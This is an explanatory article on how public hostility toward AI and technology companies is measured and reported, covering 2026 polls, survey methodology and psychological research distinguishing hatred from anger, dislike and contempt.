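# Public Hostility Toward the Technology Industry and AI: How It Is Measured, Explained and Reported

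## What it means to say that the public hates AI

Public hostility toward the technology industry and artificial intelligence (AI) includes the anger, contempt and hatred that people direct at AI systems, the companies that build them and the executives who run those companies. It became a regular subject of American news in 2026, when polls found that more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Some journalists described that result as hate. Gizmodo published *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*, which compared AI with the US immigration-enforcement agency, and Axios published *An AI hate wave is here* in May.

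The pollsters did not ask whether people hate AI. Gizmodo's figures came from an NBC News poll (2026) that asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings toward AI from very positive to very negative. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) reported the same poll using "wary," a much milder word than "hate." Axios cited polls on whether young people feel hopeful about AI and whether the technology is advancing too quickly, but a person can want slower progress without hating AI.

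Researchers seldom ask how people feel about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of 189 opinion studies published between 2014 and 2023. Some 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, and 4% concerned what they feel. When pollsters do ask about feelings, they usually supply the words. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to tick any of ten descriptions that matched their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" was chosen by 54%, "concerned" by 47%, "skeptical" by 38%, and "scared" and "hopeful" by 23% each. The list did not include "angry" or any word for hatred, so the result is not evidence for or against hatred. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm instead recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions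 aloud. It summed up their mood as widespread concern among people who use AI and see its potential, though the firm sorted the answers into categories itself.

Suppose a pollster reaches Ruth, a bookkeeper for a school district in Ohio. She opposes the data center that a developer wants to build near her town because she expects her electricity bill to rise. This is disagreement, a negative judgment that carries no ill will toward the people behind the project. She also thinks the company that makes her chatbot will break its promises about privacy. This is distrust, the expectation that the company will act badly, though she still uses the chatbot every day to draft letters. Hatred would be a lasting hostility toward something she saw as bad by nature, with a wish to remove or harm it, and Ruth doesn't feel that toward anyone. But if the pollster asked her to rate her feelings toward AI,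 she might well pick "somewhat negative", and a headline writer could then count her among the people who hate it.

Her opinions and habits are fairly common. Common Dreams cites a poll in which more than 60% of Americans opposed AI facilities in their own areas, and 18% of YouGov's respondents used AI tools at least daily. In the NBC poll, according to Gizmodo, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 56% said they used platforms such as ChatGPT. Those shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the voters must have given both answers.

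### Four objects of judgment

People who say they hate AI may mean the technology, the industry as a whole, a particular company or the executives in charge, and opinions of these differ a good deal. Ruth, for example, objects to a building, distrusts a firm and relies on a product.

The term "AI" covers many technologies. Dreksler and colleagues point out that researchers have asked about driverless cars, facial recognition, chatbots, AI in medicine and AI in general, and that support varies with the use. Even when the question just says "AI", answers depend on which effects it asks about. 46% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The share expecting positive effects was 31% for both questions.

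For the industry as a whole, Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans hold that view of "Big Tech" companies and their chief executives, taken together. The Little Tech Association, a group of about 200 technology companies, commissioned the survey, and the result supports its cause. The figure also measures opinions about power, and someone who thinks Google is too powerful may still like its maps.

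The reputations of individual AI companies differ widely. Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll ranked Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, 15th and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 68th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in America. Many people have no opinion of a company because they have not heard of it. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, found that at least 92% of registered voters had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, but only 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. Products can be better known than their makers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT.

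Familiarity matters even more with executives. In April 2026, the survey firm Verasight asked 2,000 US adults for their opinions of several technology executives. Only 2% did not know of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX (Verasight, *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*, 2026). The share was 31% for OpenAI's Sam Altman (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026) and 50% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). Yet when CNBC asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, at least 65% said no for each leader, TechSpot reported. Common Dreams lists Amodei among the leaders whom more than two-thirds distrusted. The two polls covered different age groups, but some of the young people who said they did not trust Amodei probably did not know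 who he was and were judging technology bosses in general.

### The techlash

Hostility toward the technology industry is older than the current argument about AI. In the late 2010s, press and public opinion turned against large technology companies in what became known as the "techlash". Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) traces the word to the title of a November 2013 article in *The Economist*, in which Adrian Wooldridge predicted a backlash against the sector's newly rich, as Tennant (2014) explained in *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite*. O'Toole (2019), in *techlash*, found an isolated earlier use from 2000, meaning a dislike or distrust of all things digital. Weiss-Blatt (2021), in *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, puts the turning point in 2017, with the revelations of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, along with misinformation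 and breaches of privacy. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns used data harvested from millions of Facebook users, followed in 2018. Complaints that Facebook and Google were monopolies also became louder that year, but the companies' business kept growing.

### Terms for reading a poll

Pollsters question a thousand people to describe millions, so it matters how they find those people. For a probability sample, researchers choose people at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults from a panel of this kind. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers recruited through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. In one opt-in poll, by *The Economist* and YouGov in December 2023, one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth. Undark's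 *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged that finding almost certainly wrong.

The Pew Research Center compared opt-in and probability-based samples in 2021, using three of each kind and nearly 30,000 interviews. The overall result is the title of one chapter of its report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Another chapter, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, breaks the errors down by age. In the opt-in samples, estimates for people aged 65 and over missed official figures by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29. Pew attributes much of this to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and often tick "yes" whatever the question. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in respondents claimed to have received three or four different government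 benefits in the past year, when the true figure was about 0.1%. Any striking opt-in result about young people and AI therefore needs a second source.

Only 18% of the AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues could classify used probability samples, so a reader who rejected every opt-in poll would have few surveys left. Some opt-in polls also include their own checks. Alvarez and colleagues, who used YouGov's panel, included a fictional company called Moros in their list, and only 1.8% of voters claimed to have heard of it. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that the probability label is no longer a good guide to accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, but Pew's own definitions support their point, since researchers know each household's chance of being invited but not its chance of accepting.

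*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) defines the margin of error as the range around a poll's result within which the true answer probably lies. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With 1,000 people that comes to 3.1 percentage points, the margin that NBC News gives, so the 46% of voters who felt negative about AI could be anything from about 43% to 49%. The formula accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for bogus respondents, people who refuse to take part or slanted questions. That is why Kennedy, who directs survey research at Pew, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020).

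NBC's question used a five-point rating scale, with two positive answers, two negative ones and "neutral" between them. Journalists often reduce such a scale to net favourability, the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative view. For AI that was 26 minus 46, or −20. A net figure has a larger margin of error than either percentage alone, about 5 points in this case. It also leaves out intensity, meaning how strongly people hold a view. In Verasight's April survey, Musk and Altman had similar net favourability, at −13 and −10, but 35% of adults had a very unfavourable opinion of Musk and 17% had one of Altman.

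A middle option lets survey respondents avoid taking a side. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. The first two figures alone would suggest that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but they leave out the largest group.

None of these measures captures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. NBC's interviewers also asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country from a list of nine, including the cost of living and abortion. AI was not on the list, and only 1% of voters named an issue that wasn't on it. A voter in March 2026 could easily dislike AI and still consider other issues more important.

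### The kinds of evidence

Most of the data come from the United States. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons are, so an American result may not hold elsewhere. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the public hates AI, and each suits a different question:

- Psychologists' research on emotion: what does a person have to feel, and want, before "hatred" is the right word?
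- National polls: how many people view AI negatively, how strongly, and is the number growing?
- Wording experiments, in which researchers put different versions of a question to similar groups: how much of a result comes from the question?
- Ratings of companies and executives: do people condemn the whole industry, or particular firms and leaders?
- Research on inequality: how much of the hostility is really about wealth and who gets it?
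- Studies of news and social media: do headlines and viral posts match what most people feel?
- Records of conduct, such as use, protest, votes and violence: what do people do about their opinions, and how many do anything?

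## How psychologists tell hatred from disagreement, dislike and anger

Psychologists have studied hatred much less than anger, and they disagree on whether it is an emotion, an attitude or a motive. *Why We Hate* (Fischer, Halperin and colleagues, 2018) reviews the existing research and proposes that hatred differs from similar feelings in how people judge the target and what they want to happen to it. People get angry at someone over something that person did, and they think the person could act differently. People who hate someone think that person is malicious by nature, so an apology or a change in behaviour makes little difference to them. Angry people want to correct the target, while people who hate want to eliminate it, which in the paper's definition can mean killing people, humiliating them or cutting them out of one's life.

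Contempt, like hatred, condemns a person's character, but it is cooler. Fischer and Giner-Sorolla (2016), in *Contempt*, describe it as looking down on someone as inferior and wanting to ignore or exclude them. It often develops from anger that achieved nothing. Many of the cases people recalled for researchers involved someone who had wronged them before and whom they had given up hope of changing. English speakers rarely use the word. When psychologists gave people a minute to list as many emotions as they could, "anger" came up 149 times and "contempt" twice. Pollsters would therefore probably learn little by asking about contempt by name.

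Suppose the company behind the data center promises Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, that her electricity bill will not rise, but it rises by $30 a month. Before this, she only disagreed with the plan and perhaps disliked the look of the building. If she is now angry, she wants a refund and an apology, and she may calm down when she gets them. If she feels contempt, she has decided that the executives aren't worth arguing with and throws their letters away unread. If she hates the company, a refund won't change how she feels, because she thinks the company exists to cheat people like her and she wants it gone.

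Hatred usually outlasts the event that started it. More than half of the people Halperin interviewed about their experience of hatred described an ongoing feeling, and the rest described a particular event. Fischer and colleagues therefore recognize both sudden and chronic hatred, and think each strengthens the other. A person with chronic hatred sees malice in almost anything the target does. In *Hate: A socio-functional theory of group-based hate*, Fischer adds that hatred spreads when people share it with others and when it becomes part of a group's identity.

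Asking people whether they hate something is an unreliable way to measure hatred. Halperin asked 40 Israelis to think of an event in which they had felt hatred, and all 40 immediately said they had never felt it. Some then described moments when they had wanted to drop a bomb on a large Palestinian city. But when Pretus, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *The psychology of hate*, asked Canadian students to list things they hated, one of the most common answers was "tests". People seem to deny hating other people but use the word freely about nuisances. A survey that asked about hatred directly could therefore overstate how many people hate AI and understate how many hate Sam Altman.

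### Experiments that compare hatred with other emotions

For *Hate* (2022), Martínez, van Prooijen and Van Lange ran five studies with a total of 1,074 American adults, and registered their plans before collecting data. They asked participants to describe people and groups they hated, disliked, felt angry at, held in contempt or found disgusting. Participants then rated how intense each feeling was, how long it lasted, how threatened they felt, and what they felt inclined to do.

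When the target was an individual, participants felt more threatened and more inclined to attack when they hated the person than when they felt any of the other four emotions. When the target was a group, hate was more intense than dislike, anger or contempt, but the researchers report a stronger inclination to attack only in comparison with dislike and contempt. The group results are more relevant here because an industry is more like a group than a personal enemy. They suggest that a wish to attack a technology company would not show whether someone hated it or was angry at it.

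A more recent experiment found a sharper divide between anger and hatred. Mitchell Landers, Aaron Sell, Coltan Scrivner and Anthony Lopez published it in *Evolution and Human Behavior* as "The evolutionary logic of anger and hatred", and Dolan (2026) described its design and results in *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger*. The same four researchers had already argued that hatred is a distinct emotion with its own triggers in a chapter, *The Neutralization Theory of Hatred* (Sell, Scrivner and colleagues, 2024).

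In their theory, anger is a way of bargaining. It depends on the welfare tradeoff ratio, their term for how much one person values another's welfare relative to their own. If Ruth's ratio toward her brother is one half, she will give up as much as 50 cents for him to gain a dollar. When someone's ratio toward us seems too low, we get angry and threaten to harm them or withdraw benefits, to push them to value us more. Hatred is a response to people whose existence or success makes us worse off. Bargaining with them is pointless, so we avoid them, damage their standing or try to get rid of them.

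Landers and colleagues recruited 368 people in the United States and 357 in the United Kingdom, and randomly assigned them to recall either someone they were very angry at but did not hate, or the person they hated most in the world. Participants then rated eight ways of repairing the relationship, such as asking for an apology, and eight ways of neutralising the person, such as never speaking to them again or fantasising about killing them. In both countries, the anger group strongly favoured repair, while the hatred group favoured neutralising. The hatred group also put little faith in apologies and would avoid the person even if doing so harmed their own interests.

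The instructions probably made anger and hatred look more separate than they are in everyday life. One group had to choose somebody they did not hate and the other an extreme case, so the comparison left out people who feel some of both. Even so, participants with very intense anger showed some interest in neutralising the person, which fits the idea that anger can turn into hatred when complaints fail. The researchers recorded what people said they wanted, not what they did. The results also don't show that either emotion evolved for a purpose, since people could have learned the difference.

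The evidence on anger comes from a wider range of countries than the experiment on hatred, which covered only two, both rich and English-speaking. According to *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, researchers confirmed six predictions of the bargaining theory in six cultures, one of them non-industrialised, and an independent team later confirmed them in Brazil.

### Is hatred just extreme dislike?

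Some writers have treated hatred as extreme dislike. Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that "dislike easily rises into hatred", and in an earlier study that Pretus and colleagues cite, 31% of participants considered hate and extreme dislike to be roughly the same thing. If hatred is only extreme dislike, people should rate hated things as more negative than disliked things, and the two should differ in no other way. Pretus and colleagues expected that people would also connect hated things more closely with their moral beliefs, even when a disliked thing seemed just as bad.

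In their first study, 169 students at the University of Toronto each named three things they hated and three they disliked. They rated, from 1 to 7, how closely their feelings about each thing were connected to their core moral beliefs. Hated things averaged 5.33 and disliked things 4.91. After the researchers adjusted for how negative each thing seemed, the gap remained among students who had named the hated things first but almost vanished among those who had named the disliked things first. A few of this second group explained that they had included things they hated in the first list because they didn't know a second one was coming.

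The second study avoided this problem by telling 177 students at Ohio State University about both lists in advance. The gap was 0.6 points, and it did not shrink after the adjustment. In the third study, 78 students named one thing they disliked, one they extremely disliked and one they hated, and answered a longer set of moral questions. The average ratings were:

| | Negativity (1–7) | Connection to morality (1–7) |
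|---|---|---|
| Disliked | 5.21 | 4.27 |
| Extremely disliked | 5.76 | 4.82 |
| Hated | 5.99 | 5.25 |

The difference in negativity between hated and extremely disliked things was small enough to be chance, but the difference in morality was not. This is modest evidence against the view that hatred is only very strong dislike. The moral gap was less than half a point, and when the researchers adjusted for how strongly the students held their views, it fell to 0.28 and could also have been chance. Extremely disliked things also scored well above the midpoint of the moral scale, so moral condemnation alone cannot identify hatred. Of the 103 Toronto students who answered when asked to compare their two lists, only 17 linked the hated things to morality.

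Another view is that hatred is a blend of emotions. The psychologist Robert Sternberg has argued that it may consist of contempt, anger and disgust. In the first two studies by Pretus and colleagues, students scored higher on a combined measure of those three emotions for the things they hated, as Sternberg's theory would predict. The results from Landers and colleagues fit a simple blend less well. If hatred contained much anger, people who hate someone should want an explanation or an apology, but that wish almost disappeared as hatred intensified.

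Psychologists have not settled this dispute, but by all of these accounts hatred is an extreme state, far from the "somewhat negative" feeling Ruth might report to a pollster.

### Moral conviction and opposition to AI

Pretus and colleagues took some of their moral questions from the psychologist Linda Skitka's research on "moral conviction". A moral conviction is an attitude that a person experiences as a matter of objective right and wrong rather than personal preference. People with a moral conviction about an issue tend to think that any reasonable person would agree with them, and may feel obliged to act on their view. According to the review of this research in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), they also tend to be less tolerant of opposing views, harder for a majority to sway and more active in politics.

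People resist trading away their moral convictions. Ruth's objection to the data center is practical, because she would drop it if someone guaranteed that her electricity bill wouldn't rise. Her neighbour thinks it is wrong to let a machine comfort a dying patient, and no improvement in the machine would change his mind. He has a moral conviction about one use of AI, though he may not hate anyone.

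Researchers can look for such convictions by asking people to imagine a better AI and seeing who still objects. Simon Friis and James Riley did this in a 2025 working paper, surveying 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarised the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, and Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) give more details in *Morally Repugnant AI?*. Each participant rated ten occupations, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and much more cheaply than people. Automation had majority support in 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined AI.

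About 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was. This is a share of occupations, not of people, so it does not mean that 12% of Americans reject AI on principle. Someone appalled by an AI priest could still be happy with an AI cashier.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said their view would not change if the consequences did, and that it applied to everyone. An earlier version of the paper names art, companionship and legal work as uses for which most opponents disregarded the risks and benefits.

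A majority of AI opponents can still be a minority of Americans, which is easy to miss. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a widely read blog post about the study, correctly reported that most AI opponents would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial, but did not mention how few opponents there were. If 60% of opponents were immovable, they would make up about 4% of all adults for the least opposed use of AI and 26% for the most opposed. Michael Inzlicht wrote in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), by his doctoral student Oldemburgo de Mello, that people who moralise AI are a loud minority.

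Even these shares may be too high, because some people who say that nothing would change their mind may not believe the hypothetical. Someone who thinks AI companions will always make lonely people lonelier may struggle to imagine a beneficial one, and may answer about the AI they expect to get instead. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people with moralised views usually gave practical reasons for them. Marginal Revolution's post treats such reasons as a cover for feeling, but they could also be sincere beliefs about harm that a single survey question does not change.

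*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a registered research plan, describes a study that would help to separate the two by weighing people's objections against increasing benefits. The researchers offer participants an alternative system that is 1% better, then 5%, and so on up to 100%, and record the point at which each person accepts it. They do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. Participants who refuse every offer count as "never-switchers".

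Participants' answers in the Oldemburgo de Mello study predicted their later behaviour. The researchers went back to them after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralisation score was associated with 42% lower AI use. This suggests that the views were fairly durable and that people would give up some advantage for them. It doesn't prove that moral belief caused the refusal, since people who had moralised AI may also have had less practice with it. Declining to use a product is also very different from wanting to harm anyone.

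Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor best explained the answers about different uses. They interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), however, 587 Americans judged 100 applications, which varied strongly in moral acceptability. Downes and colleagues in New Zealand also found that academics and communications staff made moral distinctions between quite similar tasks. One lecturer would use AI to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture.

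These findings are compatible. A person who condemns AI art more than most people may also condemn AI companions more than most, even if almost everyone finds one worse than the other. So some people can hold a general moral stance toward AI while the public as a whole judges case by case.

Surveys can also ask about morality directly. In Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025), 1,000 Americans rated AI from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). The most common answer was the midpoint, chosen by 39%. Another 36% rated AI as immoral, but about half of them chose the mildest of the three immoral ratings, and 8% of the sample chose "extremely immoral". These results suggest that strong moral condemnation of AI was much less common than general unease, though the survey dates from early 2025 and the shares may have changed.

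### Can people hate a technology or a company?

Most theories of hatred are about people and groups, but they fit companies reasonably well, because a company consists of people, acts on purpose and can go out of business. Fischer and colleagues note that people can hate a group for its power, values or past behaviour without knowing any of its members. They also mention hated chief executives, and suggest that ridicule and scorn may be the best way to destroy one.

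It is less clear whether people can hate a technology in this sense. Fischer and colleagues argue that people who hate a target believe it has malicious intentions, and many people would not say that about software. Someone who says "I hate AI" and does mean the technology may believe that it does harm by its nature, whatever anyone intends. That belief is close to hatred but does not attribute malice to the technology. The wish to eliminate a technology is also harder to interpret, because someone can feel nothing toward a pesticide and still want it banned because it is poisonous.

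In their third study, Pretus and colleagues told some students to name people or groups and others to name concepts or beliefs. Students rated the people and groups more negatively (5.86 against 5.45), but the two kinds of target did not differ reliably in their connection to morality. So people who say they hate an idea can connect it to morality as strongly as people who say they hate a person. However, the sample was small, and students did not have to name a technology. Hating racism may also differ from hating a political party.

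Their fourth study compared how 46 American hate groups, including neo-Nazis, described their missions on their websites with 47 threads of consumer complaints and 51 sets of employee reviews of corporations. Negative words made up 1.3% of the text on the hate sites, 1.4% in the consumer complaints and 2.1% in the employee reviews. But the hate groups used about three times as many moral words as the employees and about eight times as many as the consumers.

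Pretus and colleagues decided in advance that the complaints expressed dislike, so they have not shown that nobody hates a company. They also compared carefully written mission statements with spontaneous complaints. Their results do show that a furious tone is poor evidence of hatred. A program that counted negative words in posts about OpenAI could easily misclassify annoyed customers as people who want to destroy the company.

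### What a survey would have to ask

A survey that set out to detect hatred would first have to name its target, such as AI in general, OpenAI or Sam Altman. It would do better to avoid the word "hate", for the reasons above, and to ask about the beliefs and wishes that make up hatred. It would then have to report how many people gave the hateful answer to every question. If 40% did so on each of four questions, the share who did so on all four could be anything from 0% to 40%. The four questions are:

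- **Judged nature.** Does the respondent object to what the company has done or to what it is? A pollster could ask whether the company could become a good one if it changed its practices. Someone who says yes is more likely to be angry than to hate it.
- **Moral condemnation.** Does the respondent think the target is morally wrong, and would that change if it did more good? These need separate questions. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), researchers in nine countries measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking, for example, whether using them is morally unacceptable. They point out that finding out whether opposition depends on results would take further questions, which vary such things as legality and harm to civilians.
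- **Permanence.** Would an apology, compensation or a new chief executive make a difference? Pollsters could also ask the same people again several months later, since a single poll taken after a scandal may catch a burst of anger that soon fades.
- **The wish to harm or remove.** What does the respondent want to happen to the target? The answers should run from stricter rules, which are a form of correction, to the company's destruction or its leaders' suffering. In four studies described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), ordinary people saw the desire for someone to come to harm as the clearest mark of hate.

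## What national polls show about the extent and strength of negative views of AI

National pollsters usually ask for an overall opinion of AI, and seldom ask whether it is bad by nature or what should happen to the companies that make it. Answers to the overall question show how many people dislike AI and, when the options include words such as "very" or "extremely", how many dislike it strongly. Polls in 2026 generally found more people with negative views than positive ones, but in the polls that measured intensity, those with the most negative views made up only 17% to 29% of respondents.

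### The NBC ratings of AI and ICE

The headline that people hate AI even more than ICE rests on one question in the NBC News poll of March 2026. The pollsters gave registered voters up to 14 names of people, parties, places and other subjects, in random order, and asked them to rate their feelings toward each. The results for AI, ICE and the Democratic Party, in percentages, were:

| | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Neutral | Somewhat negative | Very negative | Net favourability |
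|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 22 | −20 |
| ICE | 26 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 47 | −18 |
| Democratic Party | 9 | 21 | 17 | 17 | 35 | −22 |

More voters felt negative about ICE (56%) than about AI (46%). AI had the lower net favourability only because fewer voters felt positive about it (26%, compared with 38% for ICE). The 2-point gap between the net scores is also too small to show whether voters disliked AI or ICE more, because its margin of error is about 8 points if people's opinions of the two are unrelated.

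One way to include intensity, which net favourability leaves out, is to score the answers from +2 for "very positive" to −2 for "very negative", with 0 for "neutral", and take the average. For every 100 voters, the sums are:

- AI: (5 × 2) + 21 − 24 − (22 × 2) = −37, an average of −0.37
- ICE: (26 × 2) + 12 − 9 − (47 × 2) = −39, an average of −0.39

ICE now has the worse score, though this gap is within sampling error too. The order depends on how much more a strong feeling should count than a mild one, which the poll can't show. AI and ICE tie if "very" counts one and a half times as much as "somewhat", while AI does worse at any lower weight and ICE at any higher one. Since hatred is a strong feeling, the most relevant figures are the shares of voters who felt "very negative", which were 47% for ICE and 22% for AI.

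Voters were also much more divided over ICE, with 73% rating it "very positive" or "very negative", compared with 27% for AI. Of the 14 names, only Pope Leo and the comedian Stephen Colbert had a smaller share of "very negative" ratings than AI, but only Iran had a smaller share of "very positive" ones. AI's poor net score is therefore due in large part to how few strong supporters it has.

A poor score doesn't always mean that people will reject something, either. The Democratic Party scored slightly lower than AI, but eight months later voters heavily preferred Democrats on the economy and almost every other issue, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). Those voters had to compare two parties and may not have liked either. Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, makes a similar comparison when she uses a chatbot she distrusts to avoid writing the letters herself.

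### How many people hold strongly negative views

Other pollsters have also found that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found this result in each. The questions varied widely, from whether AI makes people concerned or excited to whether it will do more harm than good, so the wording of any one question is unlikely to explain the negative balance.

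*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opinion of AI became less favourable in one series of polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In December 2025, 49% of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 41% an unfavourable one. By September 2026, the figures were 42% and 51%, so net favourability had fallen from +8 to −9.

The newest of Roser's five surveys is an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October 2026. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Along with the NBC and Navigator polls, it shows how many people chose the strongest answers:

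- In the NBC poll, 22% felt very negative about AI and 5% very positive.
- In Navigator's September poll, 29% had a very unfavourable view and 13% a very favourable one.
- In the ABC poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The ABC poll had the largest negative majority of the three but the smallest share of people at the negative extreme. The answer choices probably explain both results. Nearly everyone in that poll called AI either good or bad, whereas 27% of NBC's voters were neutral. "Extremely" is a stronger word than "very", so fewer people choose it.

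Based on these figures, the share of Americans who hate AI is probably no higher than roughly 17% to 29%, since anyone who hated it would presumably choose the harshest answer available. The share could be much lower, because people may also choose that answer out of fear. This upper limit applies only to hatred of AI itself, since someone could think fairly well of the technology and still hate the head of an AI company.

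Fear of AI is common. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has good reason to call it extremely bad, and can do so without bearing ill will toward anyone. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, which Roser also cites, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe this risk exists. But "somewhat concerned" could describe someone who thinks the danger is remote, so ABC's 33% is a better guide to how many people take it very seriously.

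Many people judge AI less harshly when they think about their own lives. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, a much closer result than the one for society. But 15% called it extremely bad for them, almost as many as called it extremely bad for society. Some of these are probably the same people, which would mean that a small group of Americans has a very low opinion of AI whether asked about themselves or about society.

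Polls on what should happen to AI suggest that most critics want to restrain it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that in September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too quickly, 25% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The headline result of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Slowing AI is closer to correcting it than to eliminating it, though a minority may still want it gone.

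Democrats are now more negative about AI than Republicans, though the size of the gap depends on the question. In the poll Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called it bad for society. The Associated Press and its research partners found that the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Democrats accounted for much of that increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

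Some of this gap may come from Democrats rating AI more harshly because they connect it with President Trump, though these polls can't show whether they do. ABC News reported that he had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and had met several technology leaders at the White House in September.

### Pew's repeated question about concern

A single poll can't show whether feeling against AI is growing, and pollsters often change their questions from one year to the next. The most useful exception is a question that Pew has asked since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited? Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results for all six years, the latest from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults:

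| | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. The overall figure has hardly moved since. Despite stories about a "hate wave" in 2026, concern was only 2 points higher that year than in 2025, a difference that could easily be chance.

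The steady total hides large changes within age groups. These are the percentages who felt more concerned than excited:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Estimates for one age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but changes this large are probably not due to chance. The share of adults under 30 who felt more excited than concerned also fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. So there is good evidence that young Americans have turned against AI in recent years, but most of the shift in the public as a whole had happened by 2023.

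Roser points out that the 2021 question was worded differently. It began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". This may explain part of the change since 2021, but it would not explain why the views of younger and older adults later moved in opposite directions.

Concern about AI is weak evidence that someone dislikes it, and even weaker evidence that they are hostile to it. A parent may be concerned about a daughter's new job and still be glad she has it. The 37% who chose Pew's middle option, equally concerned and excited, could include some people with strong feelings on both sides and others who hardly think about AI.

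#### Jobs and the concern of young adults

Worry about jobs is one likely reason for the rise in concern among young adults. Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% among all adults and from 61% to 73% among those under 30. Only 5% of all adults expected more jobs.

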